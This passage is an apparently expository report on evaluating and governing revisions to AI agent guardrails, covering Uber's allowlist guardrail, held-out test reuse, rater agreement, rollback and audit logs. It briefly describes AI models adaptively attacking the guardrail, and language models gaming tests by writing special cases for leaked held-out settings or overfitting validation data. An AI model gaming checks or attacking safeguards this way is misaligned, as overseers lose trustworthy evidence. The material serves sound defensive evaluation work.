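In *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, Lonkar (2026) proposes a similar order for changes an agent makes to itself. The frozen revision must beat the current version by a worthwhile margin on at least one main measure and stay within a set tolerance of a fixed reference version on every protected measure. The fixed reference prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed, as they could under Sangfor's release rule. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, but not on a real agent.

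### Uber's Persona Guardrail

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) reports that Uber follows most of these steps for its customer-facing agents. Each agent has a plain-language allowlist of what it should handle, and a language model allows or blocks each message by comparing it with that list. An allowlist describes permitted actions instead of harms, but it can overfit in the same way because software proposes new wording from past errors.

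Uber tests each revision on three pools of examples. The "golden" pool has clear cases that every version should get right, the adversarial pool has attacks and difficult borderline cases, and the production pool is a sample of live traffic. A revision has to meet preset limits on all three, so one that stops more attacks still fails if it blocks too many ordinary requests.

The program that proposes changes receives only errors from the discovery set. It can't change labels, because it could then remove an error by relabelling the case. It also can't approve its own draft or edit the live policy, and a person reviews every revision before it goes live.

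A stronger language model labels live traffic without access to the guardrail's labels. People then check the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree, since both models can make the same mistake.

Pal and colleagues tested several versions on 2,000 messages for four agents, which handle office work, Slack, banking and travel. Of the messages, 1,004 were permitted and 996 were violations, either attacks or requests outside the agent's job.

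| Version | Accuracy | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 85.7% | 25.0% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist after one revision | 95.9% | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Revised allowlist plus a blocklist | 94.9% | 2.0% | 8.2% |

The revision cut missed violations from 99 to 47 without adding false blocks. But Pal and colleagues wrote the revision after studying errors on these same messages, so some of the improvement could be overfitting. They therefore also split the messages into halves and thirds and tested each version on a part that had not influenced it.

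| Version and test part | Accuracy | Missed violations | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, first half | 92.4% | 11.0% | 4.2% |
| First revision, second half | 96.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Original, first third | 91.9% | 11.5% | 4.8% |
| First revision, second third | 96.1% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| Second revision, last third | 96.7% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

The evidence for the first revision is good. If the thirds are equal in size, a fall in missed violations from 11.5% to 5.1% would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. The evidence for the second revision is weaker. Missed violations fell from about 17 to 9, which would happen by chance about 11% of the time. False blocks rose from about 9 to 13, which could easily be chance.

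Each version was also tested on different messages, so one part may have been easier than another. Testing all three versions on the last third would have avoided this, because none of them was based on it.

Adding the blocklist stopped 27 more violations but blocked 46 more permitted messages. Pal and colleagues conclude that the allowlist works better alone. The case against the blocklist is even stronger when violations are rare. If 100 of every 10,000 messages were violations, the blocklist would stop about 3 more of them and block about 450 more permitted messages.

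The labels in this benchmark come from the allowlists that the guardrail enforces, so the test shows how well the guardrail follows the allowlists, not whether the allowlists are right. The office company should also ask reviewers to label some actions by their potential harm, without looking at the current rules.

Pal and colleagues also had six AI models attack the guardrail over several attempts, adapting as they went. Attackers given the exact wording of the allowlist did best, but the guardrail still blocked more than 85% of the strongest model's attacks. The attacking models refused to write 17% to 71% of first attempts, so a determined person might do better.

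### Keeping related examples together

If variants of one attack are in both the discovery set and the held-out set, a revision can pass the test by fitting that attack. For live traffic, Uber keeps related conversations, near-duplicates and variants from one attack campaign in the same set. Its benchmark is more vulnerable because only 83.1% of the 2,076 messages written for it are unique, and many attacks come from templates with different names or addresses filled in. Pal and colleagues say only that the halves and thirds are disjoint, so variants of one template may have been in several parts.

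In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how misleading an ordinary random split between training and test data can be, using detectors of malicious prompts trained on 18 datasets. When the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, one detector had an area under the ROC curve of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested the detector on it, the area fell to 0.912. The detector therefore ranked a benign prompt above a malicious one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. The detectors had partly learned to recognise the style of each dataset.

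The office company can use its incident, employee and attacker records to keep related actions together. It could also hold out all of the latest month, because a new version will only be applied to cases that arrive after the ones used to build it.

### How many examples a test needs

If a guardrail makes no errors in n independent cases, the company can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below

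1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Cases without an error | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The company needs enough harmful actions to measure missed harms, and enough permitted ones to measure false blocks. A representative set of 150 held-out examples would include about 60 harmful actions and 90 permitted ones. Even if the guardrail classified all of them correctly, it could still miss up to 4.9% of harms and block up to 3.3% of permitted actions.

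To show that the error rate is below 1%, the company needs 300 cases if the guardrail gets none wrong, or about 470 if it gets one wrong. If the 300 cases are variants of only 75 attacks, and variants always get the same verdict, a perfect score shows only that the error rate is below 3.9%.

When the company runs both versions on the same cases, it can compare them by looking at the verdicts that changed, as in SafeHarbor's growth test. Suppose the new version corrects ten errors and introduces two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence of improvement. If the new version corrects eight errors and introduces three, the probability is 23%, and the company should collect more cases.

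For severe harms, the company can also keep a list of known cases that every version must block. This test shows whether a revision has undone an earlier fix, but passing it is weak evidence about the overall error rate. For example, if the list has only five password leaks and a version blocks them all, its true rate of missed leaks could still be as high as 45%.

### Results for each category

An overall score can hide poor performance in one category. Uber's revised allowlist was 95.9% accurate overall, but it wrongly blocked 6.4% of permitted messages for the banking agent and only 0.8% for the travel agent. It caught 98.4% of requests outside the banking agent's job, compared with 85.6% for the Slack agent.

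Results also vary by type of violation. A blocklist alone stopped 87.2% of attacks but only 14.5% of harmless requests outside the agent's job.

The company should therefore report missed harms and false blocks for every leaf, along with the number of cases in each calculation. With many leaves, a few will probably look bad by chance, so the company should usually label more cases before rejecting a revision over a poor result in a leaf with few cases. If that leaf covers a severe harm, the company should hold the revision back while it labels them.

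### Why held-out examples wear out

Each time the company uses a test result to decide what to try next, the held-out examples influence the taxonomy a little. After enough rounds, they no longer provide an independent test.

Suppose the company tests 20 revisions on 150 held-out examples, and every revision has the same true accuracy as the current version, 78%. If their results were independent, the best would score about 84% by luck. Revisions of the same taxonomy give the same verdict on most examples, so the gain from luck would be smaller, but it would still make a useless revision look good.

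In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) built a classifier for random labels, which no classifier can predict more than 50% of the time. They used 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features. From the features that matched the labels in both sets, their program picked the 500 that matched best in training and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples because those examples had helped to choose the features.

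They proposed a "reusable holdout", which puts a program called Thresholdout between the developer and the held-out examples:

1. The developer submits a version, and the program scores it on both the training and held-out examples.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns the training score. The developer learns only that the scores roughly agree.
3. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
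4. When the budget runs out, the developer needs new held-out examples.

In the experiment with random labels, this prevented overfitting. In theory, a developer can test a huge number of versions this way, as long as few of them overfit.

But the guarantee is of limited use to the office company. It assumes that examples are independent and come from an unchanging source, which is rarely true of attacks. For 20 revisions, with each answer accurate to within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence, the theorem also requires about 1.1 million held-out examples, even if no revision overfits. If the company had fixed all 20 revisions in advance, a standard bound would require only about 330. Dwork and colleagues say the theorem's settings aren't meant for direct use. Their experiment worked with looser settings, but it still had 10,000 held-out examples.

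*The Ladder* (2015) proposed a simpler way to limit what a developer learns. It was meant to make public leaderboards more reliable in machine learning competitions, where entrants had been overfitting to them. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version, in which AI agents developing models learned only whether each attempt beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, these agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. On the five classification tasks, accuracy on the reused examples was within 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on untouched ones.

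The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on held-out examples. The company should therefore hide the validation examples from the software that proposes changes, as well as limiting the number of tests.

Bertran and colleagues also give a margin of error for this yes-or-no feedback:

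√(ln(2N/δ) / 2n)

Here n is the number of held-out examples, N is the number of feedback patterns that could have led to the current version, and δ is the accepted chance of error. Suppose the company allows 20 tests and at most three improvements, and splits a 5% chance of error equally among the improvements. With 300 held-out examples, the margin is 8.9 percentage points for the first improvement and 12.9 for the third. To reduce the third margin to 5 points, the company would need about 2,000 examples.

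Even a description of the held-out cases can spoil them. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three leading language models write faster programs for graphics chips. Of 53 programs that were faster in the tested settings, 16 did not show the improvement in a held-out setting, mostly because the models had tuned the code to the tested settings. In three tasks, the instructions accidentally revealed the held-out setting, and some models wrote a special case for it and passed. When Gallego removed the disclosure, those special cases disappeared. A model that knew the company's held-out cases could similarly write an exemption for each one.

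The company could keep two held-out sets, one for routine comparisons and one used only for release decisions. After a fixed number of tests, it can move the used examples into the discovery set and replace them with newly labelled actions.

### Whether people can apply the new distinction

Unclear labels make a test result hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues also tested 180 messages that combined a permitted request with a forbidden one, and the guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The false-block rate is 3.6% if these messages count as violations and 17.1% if they count as permitted, even though the guardrail's verdicts are the same. The company has to decide how to label such cases before it sees the results.

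It should also check that two people who read the new definition separately would sort the same actions in the same way. The share of cases on which they agree is misleading, because they would agree on some by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is at the level expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers each label 40 of 100 actions harmful, and agree on 80 actions. Chance agreement is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.58. With 100 actions, the true value could be from about 0.42 to 0.75.

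Kappa can be low even when reviewers agree on nearly everything. If two reviewers each label 5 of 100 actions harmful and agree on 92 of the 100, kappa is only 0.16. *Code as a Weapon* (2026), which tests how AI models respond to requests for malicious code, therefore reports raw agreement alongside kappa where one label dominates. The company should do the same for rare harms.

People generally find narrow categories harder to apply than broad ones. In *The Body as Status* (2026), which classified TikTok fitness videos by their risk to body image, agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.78 to 0.94 for the main category and 0.58 to 0.81 for the exact subcategory. The coders had discussed their disagreements before kappa was calculated, so their independent agreement was probably lower.

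How consistently people apply a taxonomy also depends on what they are classifying. *ATBench* (2026) had three people classify 50 unsafe agent runs along the same three dimensions as AgentDoG. On average, they matched the final labels 85% of the time for the source of the risk and for the resulting harm, but only 67% of the time for how the agent failed. These figures aren't corrected for chance.

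Borderline cases also lower agreement. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) collected prompts that a strong guardrail model had misjudged. Kappa for labeling these prompts harmful or safe was 0.55, and 27.5% of them got a different label from the one in the original dataset. Revisions often concern borderline cases, so the company should include plenty of them when it tests a new definition.

Replacing the reviewers with a language model doesn't solve the problem. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three automated safety judges agreed with one another at kappas of only 0.47 to 0.66. *IndicSafe* (2026) compared GPT-4o's judgments with people's and found kappas from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

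Low agreement between raters can show which definition needs work. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people classified 536 failures by groups of AI agents. They agreed least on the category for repeated or stalled progress (kappa 0.374), which led to an explicit rule for deciding when it applies. *CoPE* (2025), which describes a model for labelling online content, required each of its written policies to produce at least 0.9 agreement between raters.

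High agreement doesn't make a distinction useful, though. Reviewers would agree perfectly on which messages were sent on a Friday.

### When experts disagree about the policy

A possible objection to this test is that experts may disagree because they want different policies, in which case a clearer definition won't help. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found strong evidence of this in mental health. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses using shared instructions. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually consider the minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each psychiatrist gave a coherent reason for their approach. For example, one put safety first and another put keeping the person engaged first, so an average of their ratings would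 represent a policy that none of them held.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement among annotators. Mistakes need better training and checks, ambiguous wording needs a clearer policy, and differences in values need discussion about whose views the policy should reflect. They add that ambiguity and differences in values can be hard to tell apart, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

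The objection is a good reason not to reject a category just because kappa is low. But the guardrail still has to handle each action, so someone with authority over the policy has to choose a rule. The company could ask each reviewer what the written rule requires in a given case and what it should require. If reviewers disagree on the first question, the wording needs work. If they agree on the first but not the second, the wording is clear and the dispute is about policy.

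The company shouldn't drop disputed cases from the test, because that would make the guardrail look better than it is. It can report them separately, and have the guardrail ask a person to confirm such actions instead of blocking them. Disputes should be rarer for an office agent than in psychiatry, because reviewers can look up whether a recipient is new, although they may well argue about whether a file is confidential.

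### Shadow running and limited release

Tests on stored examples can miss problems that appear only in live use. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared isolated tests with shadow running for software that controls physical agents such as robots. On average, shadow running found 17 more cases of policy drift and 8 more cases of unstable retries per trial.

Labelling the actions on which the two versions disagree also uses reviewers' time efficiently. If the office agent takes 10,000 actions in a month and verdict churn is 2%, reviewers can compare the versions by labelling 200 actions. They should also label a sample of the rest, including actions that both versions allowed, to find errors that the versions share.

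A limited release can show how staff and attackers respond when the new version blocks something, which shadow running can't, but it will detect only large problems. Suppose the new version decides 5% of the month's actions, or 500, and the old version's false-block rate is 3.6%. If that rate doubled, there would be about 18 more false blocks, which the company would probably notice. A rise of one percentage point would add only 5, and chance typically moves the count by about 4. If 1% of actions are attacks, the new version would decide only about five attacks, far too few to measure missed harms.

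*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) warns that when a company releases a model in response to drift, the traffic it uses for comparison is also shifting. The company should therefore run the old and new versions over the same weeks and assign tasks to them at random, instead of comparing this month with last month.

Uber uses the same frozen copy of a policy for shadow running, limited release and full release, so the version that goes live is the one that passed the earlier stages. Pal and colleagues report that in production the guardrail blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and allows fewer than 2% of violations.

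### Restoring the old version

If the limited release goes badly, Uber stops it and keeps or restores the previous policy. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a platform that speeds this up by running several versions of a guardrail side by side. Developers can't alter a version once it is running, so they only need to redirect traffic to return to an earlier one.

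When the company rolls back a revision, it has to restore everything that affects verdicts. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends rolling back the whole configuration together, because a model may depend on a particular search index or way of preparing data. For the office guardrail, the configuration includes the tree, the rules, the thresholds, the embedding model and the judging model's instructions. The company should rehearse the rollback, since it can fail. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, rollbacks succeeded only 78% of the time when sensors became noisy.

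Restoring the old version of the taxonomy also brings back its weaknesses. If the company made the revision to stop a current attack, it should keep a narrow, temporary block on that attack after it reverts.

Lonkar points out that a rollback can't reverse what an agent has already done outside the system. If the new version lets the agent email a password file to a stranger, restoring the old version won't retrieve the file. For severe harms, the company could therefore block an action during the limited release if either version would block it. Staff would get some extra false blocks for a few weeks, but the new version couldn't let through any severe harm that the old one would have stopped.

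## Keeping a record that an auditor can follow

During a limited release, two versions of the guardrail make decisions in the same week, so the date of a decision doesn't show which rules applied to it. Months later, an auditor may need to know which rules applied, for example if a client complains that the agent sent its contract to a competitor. The auditor must be able to reproduce the decision and find out why the company created the category it was based on. Managers will also want to know whether leaks have become rarer, so the auditor must be able to compare harm counts from before and after a revision.

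A readable tree isn't enough for any of this, because it contains today's categories, not the ones in force when the agent sent the contract. It might include a leaf called "unusual end-of-week transfers" without showing that the leaf is based on 40 Friday messages. It also has no counts from earlier versions.

### What to write down

The company needs a record for every change to the taxonomy. Suppose it splits "sends company data outside" by recipient, then tests the split on 300 newly reviewed actions, 120 of them harmful. The record for the new leaf could look like this:

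| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permanent identifier | H-0112 |
| Name | Company data to a new recipient |
| Parent | H-0047, "sends company data outside" |
| Definition | The agent sends company data to an address that nobody at the company had written to before this message |
| Rule | Block (the parent's old rule was to allow) |
| Examples used | 600 reviewed actions, 240 harmful, with incident numbers; 20 candidate distinctions tried |
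| Reason | 72% of actions with new recipients were harmful, against 17% with known ones |
| Test results | On 300 held-out actions, the whole revision cut missed harms from 120 to 34 and raised false blocks from 0 to 36 |
| Approver | Head of information security, 24 June 2026 |
| In force | Version 14, from 1 July 2026 |

An auditor needs the number of candidates to judge whether the split could be luck. The test results show that the split has a drawback and that the approver had the chance to see it.

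Each decision also needs its own log entry, with the version number, the category identifier and the facts the guardrail relied on. The log should record these facts as they were at the time of the decision, because they can change. For example, if a staff member overrides the block and sends the message, the recipient is no longer new. Unless the log shows that the recipient was new at the time, an auditor who looks up the address the next day will conclude that the guardrail made a mistake.

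Reproducing a decision also requires the rest of the configuration, which is one use for frozen policy copies like Uber's. Even then, a language model may give a different answer the second time, or the supplier may have withdrawn the model, so the company should keep the rules the guardrail retrieved and the model's original output. Asking a model for an explanation months later is no substitute, because its answer may have nothing to do with why the guardrail acted.

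An auditor can test the log by replaying a random sample of decisions. If 200 replayed decisions all match the log, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of all decisions would fail to replay.

### Codes that change their meaning

The identifier in the record has to be permanent, which Llama Guard's category codes are not. The documentation for Meta's *Llama Guard 2* lists 11 harm categories, coded S1 to S11. In *Llama Guard 3*, codes S5 to S11 have different meanings.

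| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Specialised advice | Defamation |
| S6 | Privacy | Specialised advice |
| S7 | Intellectual property | Privacy |
| S8 | Indiscriminate weapons | Intellectual property |
| S9 | Hate | Indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | Self-harm | Hate |
| S11 | Sexual content | Self-harm |

Meta inserted defamation in the middle of the list, which moved every later category down by one. Sexual content became S12, and Meta also added elections and code interpreter abuse as S13 and S14. If Meta had put defamation at the end, every old code would have kept its meaning.

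Suppose an operator sends every S10 case to a team trained to help people at risk of self-harm. After an upgrade, that team receives hate speech cases, and the self-harm cases go wherever S11 cases went before. Monthly counts by code also become misleading. If a product has 40 cases of specialised advice, 12 of privacy and 5 of defamation each month, the upgrade makes the S5 count fall from 40 to 5 and the S6 count rise from 12 to 40.

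The raw log wouldn't show the mistake, because the model returns only "unsafe" and a list of codes such as "S1,S2". Operators can replace the list of categories, so a code can't be interpreted without the version the model was given. One message can also have several codes, so the category counts can add up to more than the number of incidents.

Names aren't reliable identifiers either. On NVIDIA's page on Llama Guard 4, defamation is still S5 and specialised advice is still S6, but S3 has changed from "Sex Crimes" to "Sex-Related Crimes" and S4 from "Child Exploitation" to "Child Sexual Exploitation". An auditor can't tell from the names alone whether the categories' boundaries also changed.

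The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, handles this better. It moves machinery from one list of product laws to another, deleting point 1 of the first list but leaving the remaining points with their old numbers. A new set of codes based on that list starts at 0102, so the number that machinery would have had stays unused. When the company removes a category, it can likewise retire the identifier and never reuse it.

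### Keeping counts comparable

Permanent identifiers prevent mix-ups, but they don't show how many of last quarter's incidents would fall under this quarter's definitions. Suppose the category for leaks has 100 incidents a quarter and is then split, so that 70 of them count as leaks to new recipients and 30 as leaks to known ones. If the software that draws the managers' chart continues the old line with the larger new category, the line drops from 100 to 70 even though the number of leaks hasn't changed.

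| Quarter | Actual leaks | Chart without conversion | Chart with conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 (after the split) | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 110 | 77 | 110 |

The managers' chart shows leaks falling by 30% in the third quarter, although nothing has changed. By the fourth quarter leaks are up 10%, but the chart still shows them 23% below where they started.

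After a clean split like this one, the company can correct the chart by adding the two new categories together. When incidents move between categories, it has to classify the same sample of cases under both versions of the taxonomy and publish the result as a conversion table.

When the United States began coding deaths under the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases in 1999, the National Center for Health Statistics took deaths from 1996, already coded under the ninth revision, and coded them again under the tenth. For each cause, it divided the new count by the old one to get a "comparability ratio". The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was about 0.70, mainly because the new rules more often treat pneumonia as a consequence of some other illness. Without the ratio, the change in coding would have looked like a fall of almost a third in deaths from influenza and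 pneumonia.

Suppose the office company replaces two headings, "sends company data outside" and "unapproved payments", with "data leaks" and "fraud". Reviewers classify 150 incidents both ways:

| Old heading | Data leaks | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends company data outside | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Unapproved payments | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 75 | 150 |

The company can now restate earlier quarters. If an old quarter had 120 incidents under the first heading and 40 under the second, the estimate for data leaks is 0.7 × 120 + 0.1 × 40, or 88. The estimate for fraud is 0.3 × 120 + 0.9 × 40, or 72.

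These are estimates, and the company should publish their margins of error. With 100 incidents, a measured share of 70% could mean a true share anywhere from about 60% to 78%. To estimate the share to within 3 percentage points, reviewers would have to classify about 900 incidents.

The shares can also go out of date. In the recipient split, if attackers shift towards new recipients so that 85 of 100 leaks go to them instead of 70, dividing 85 by the old share of 0.70 gives an estimated total of 121 leaks instead of 100. The company should therefore keep classifying a small sample under the old version for as long as anyone uses the old trend line. The sample should include permitted actions, because a new definition may count some of them as harmful.

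### Keeping what a merge replaces

A conversion table covers the totals, but an auditor examining a single rule also needs the rules it came from. *All-Mem* (Lv, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that preserves them. All-Mem is a memory system for conversational agents, not a guardrail, but it also has to split, merge and update a growing collection of entries.

Each entry contains the original evidence, which the system never edits, and a summary, which the system can rewrite. When a language model proposes a merge with enough confidence (0.9 by default), ordinary code creates a new entry, archives the old ones and links the new entry back to them. Archived entries no longer appear in normal searches, but the system can still reach all of them by following links.

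Archiving old entries and following links back to them both raised the system's F1 score on a test of long conversations. The score was 52.2 with both, 47.6 when Lv and colleagues left every old entry in the normal search, and 50.1 when they stopped the system from following the links. A guardrail's old rules should likewise stay out of live decisions but remain available to auditors. Similar links in SafeHarbor's merged rules would let an auditor see which case each exemption came from.

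The links show what the system merged, but not whether the merge was correct. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that a bad merge still changes what the search finds, and that keeping everything raises privacy problems. Privacy is a serious concern for the office company, whose evidence includes payroll files and private email. The company could delete the text of a message after a fixed period and keep the label and the facts that the rule used. An auditor could then still check the counts, but not whether the reviewer had labelled the message correctly.

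### What an automated audit can establish

EVOLVE, the guardrail that names new risk categories as it runs, audits its own checking programs before it reuses them. It runs each program in an isolated environment, and then a language model examines the code for faulty logic and ten known kinds of software weakness, such as writing sensitive data to log files. If a program fails, the model repairs it and tries again, up to three times. EVOLVE discards programs that still fail.

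The audit is useful. Yang and colleagues asked security researchers, who did not see the model's verdicts, to inspect 360 programs from before the audit and 360 from after the repairs. The researchers found weaknesses in 86 of the first group and 26 of the second. Of the 335 repaired programs that the model had labeled safe, they found a weakness in only 6 (1.8%).

Agreement between the model and the researchers rose from 92.5% to 96.9% because the second group had fewer weaknesses to disagree about, not because the model got better at finding them. The model missed 12 of the 86 weaknesses in the first group (14%) and 6 of the 26 in the second (23%).

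The audit also covers only the programs. In Yang and colleagues' published algorithm, a new risk category joins the library even if its program fails the audit or EVOLVE determines that no program is necessary. In one run of 252 cases, the library grew from 4 categories to 17 in this way. The audit isn't fully independent either, because the same underlying model writes and audits the programs, under different instructions, and may miss the same things both times.

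A well-written program can also enforce a bad rule. Yang and colleagues include one that reports a risk when an action copies or moves something to a temporary folder. Such a program could have none of the ten weaknesses and still block a lot of ordinary office work.

A code audit would not detect overfitting either. Yang and colleagues froze the library from the 252-case run and gave it to GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 62.7% to 78.2%. But they measured this on the same 252 cases that produced the library. A record that lists the examples behind each category would let an auditor notice the overlap at once.

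Software can check much of the office company's record in the same way. It can confirm that no identifier appears twice, that each decision cites a version that was in force at the time, and that no held-out example was also in the discovery set. It can't confirm that the labels are right, or that the head of security read the test results before approving them, so an auditor has to re-label a sample of cases and talk to people.

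### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk AI systems have yet to take effect. The 2026 amendment postponed them because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that the Act covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, including companies based outside the EU.

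Once the duties apply, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Its provider (whoever develops it or sells it under their own name) and any organisation that uses it must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That is too short for most of the comparisons in this section, so a company that wants to compare one year with the next will have to keep its logs longer.

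The office company's guardrail probably isn't high-risk, because it screens ordinary email. It could become high-risk if the agent started ranking job applicants. A guardrail can also count as high-risk if it is a "safety component" of certain regulated products. The European Union narrowed that term in 2026, and a component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Preventing data leaks doesn't obviously serve that purpose.

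After a substantial modification, the provider of a high-risk system has to repeat the assessment that shows the system complies with the Act. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are exempt from them until their design changes significantly. Neither the article that grants this exemption nor the recital that explains it mentions harm categories, so it is unclear whether adding one leaf, or even fifty, would count as a significant change. A provider that relies on the exemption will need a dated record of what it changed.

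Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The regulation lists prompt guardrails as a possible safeguard, and under the regulation safeguards should work "demonstrably". Providers that rely on a guardrail therefore need test results for the version they are running.

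There is still little official guidance. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems has been published, and it covers quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply, but there is no such standard yet for logs.

American medical device law has a more developed model for managing change. The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make to its software, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. Similarly, under the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and had assessed at the start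 don't count as substantial modifications.

A plan of this kind suits a taxonomy with fixed headings much better than one like EVOLVE's, because nobody can describe a category that software has yet to invent. The office company's plan might let software add a leaf under an existing heading if three conditions hold on at least 300 held-out actions: no known severe case gets through, no exemption changes, and the false-block rate rises by no more than one percentage point. Every other change would need a person's approval. The new-recipient split would have failed the last condition because it blocked 36 of the 180 permitted actions in its test (20%), so it would have needed the approval that its record shows.
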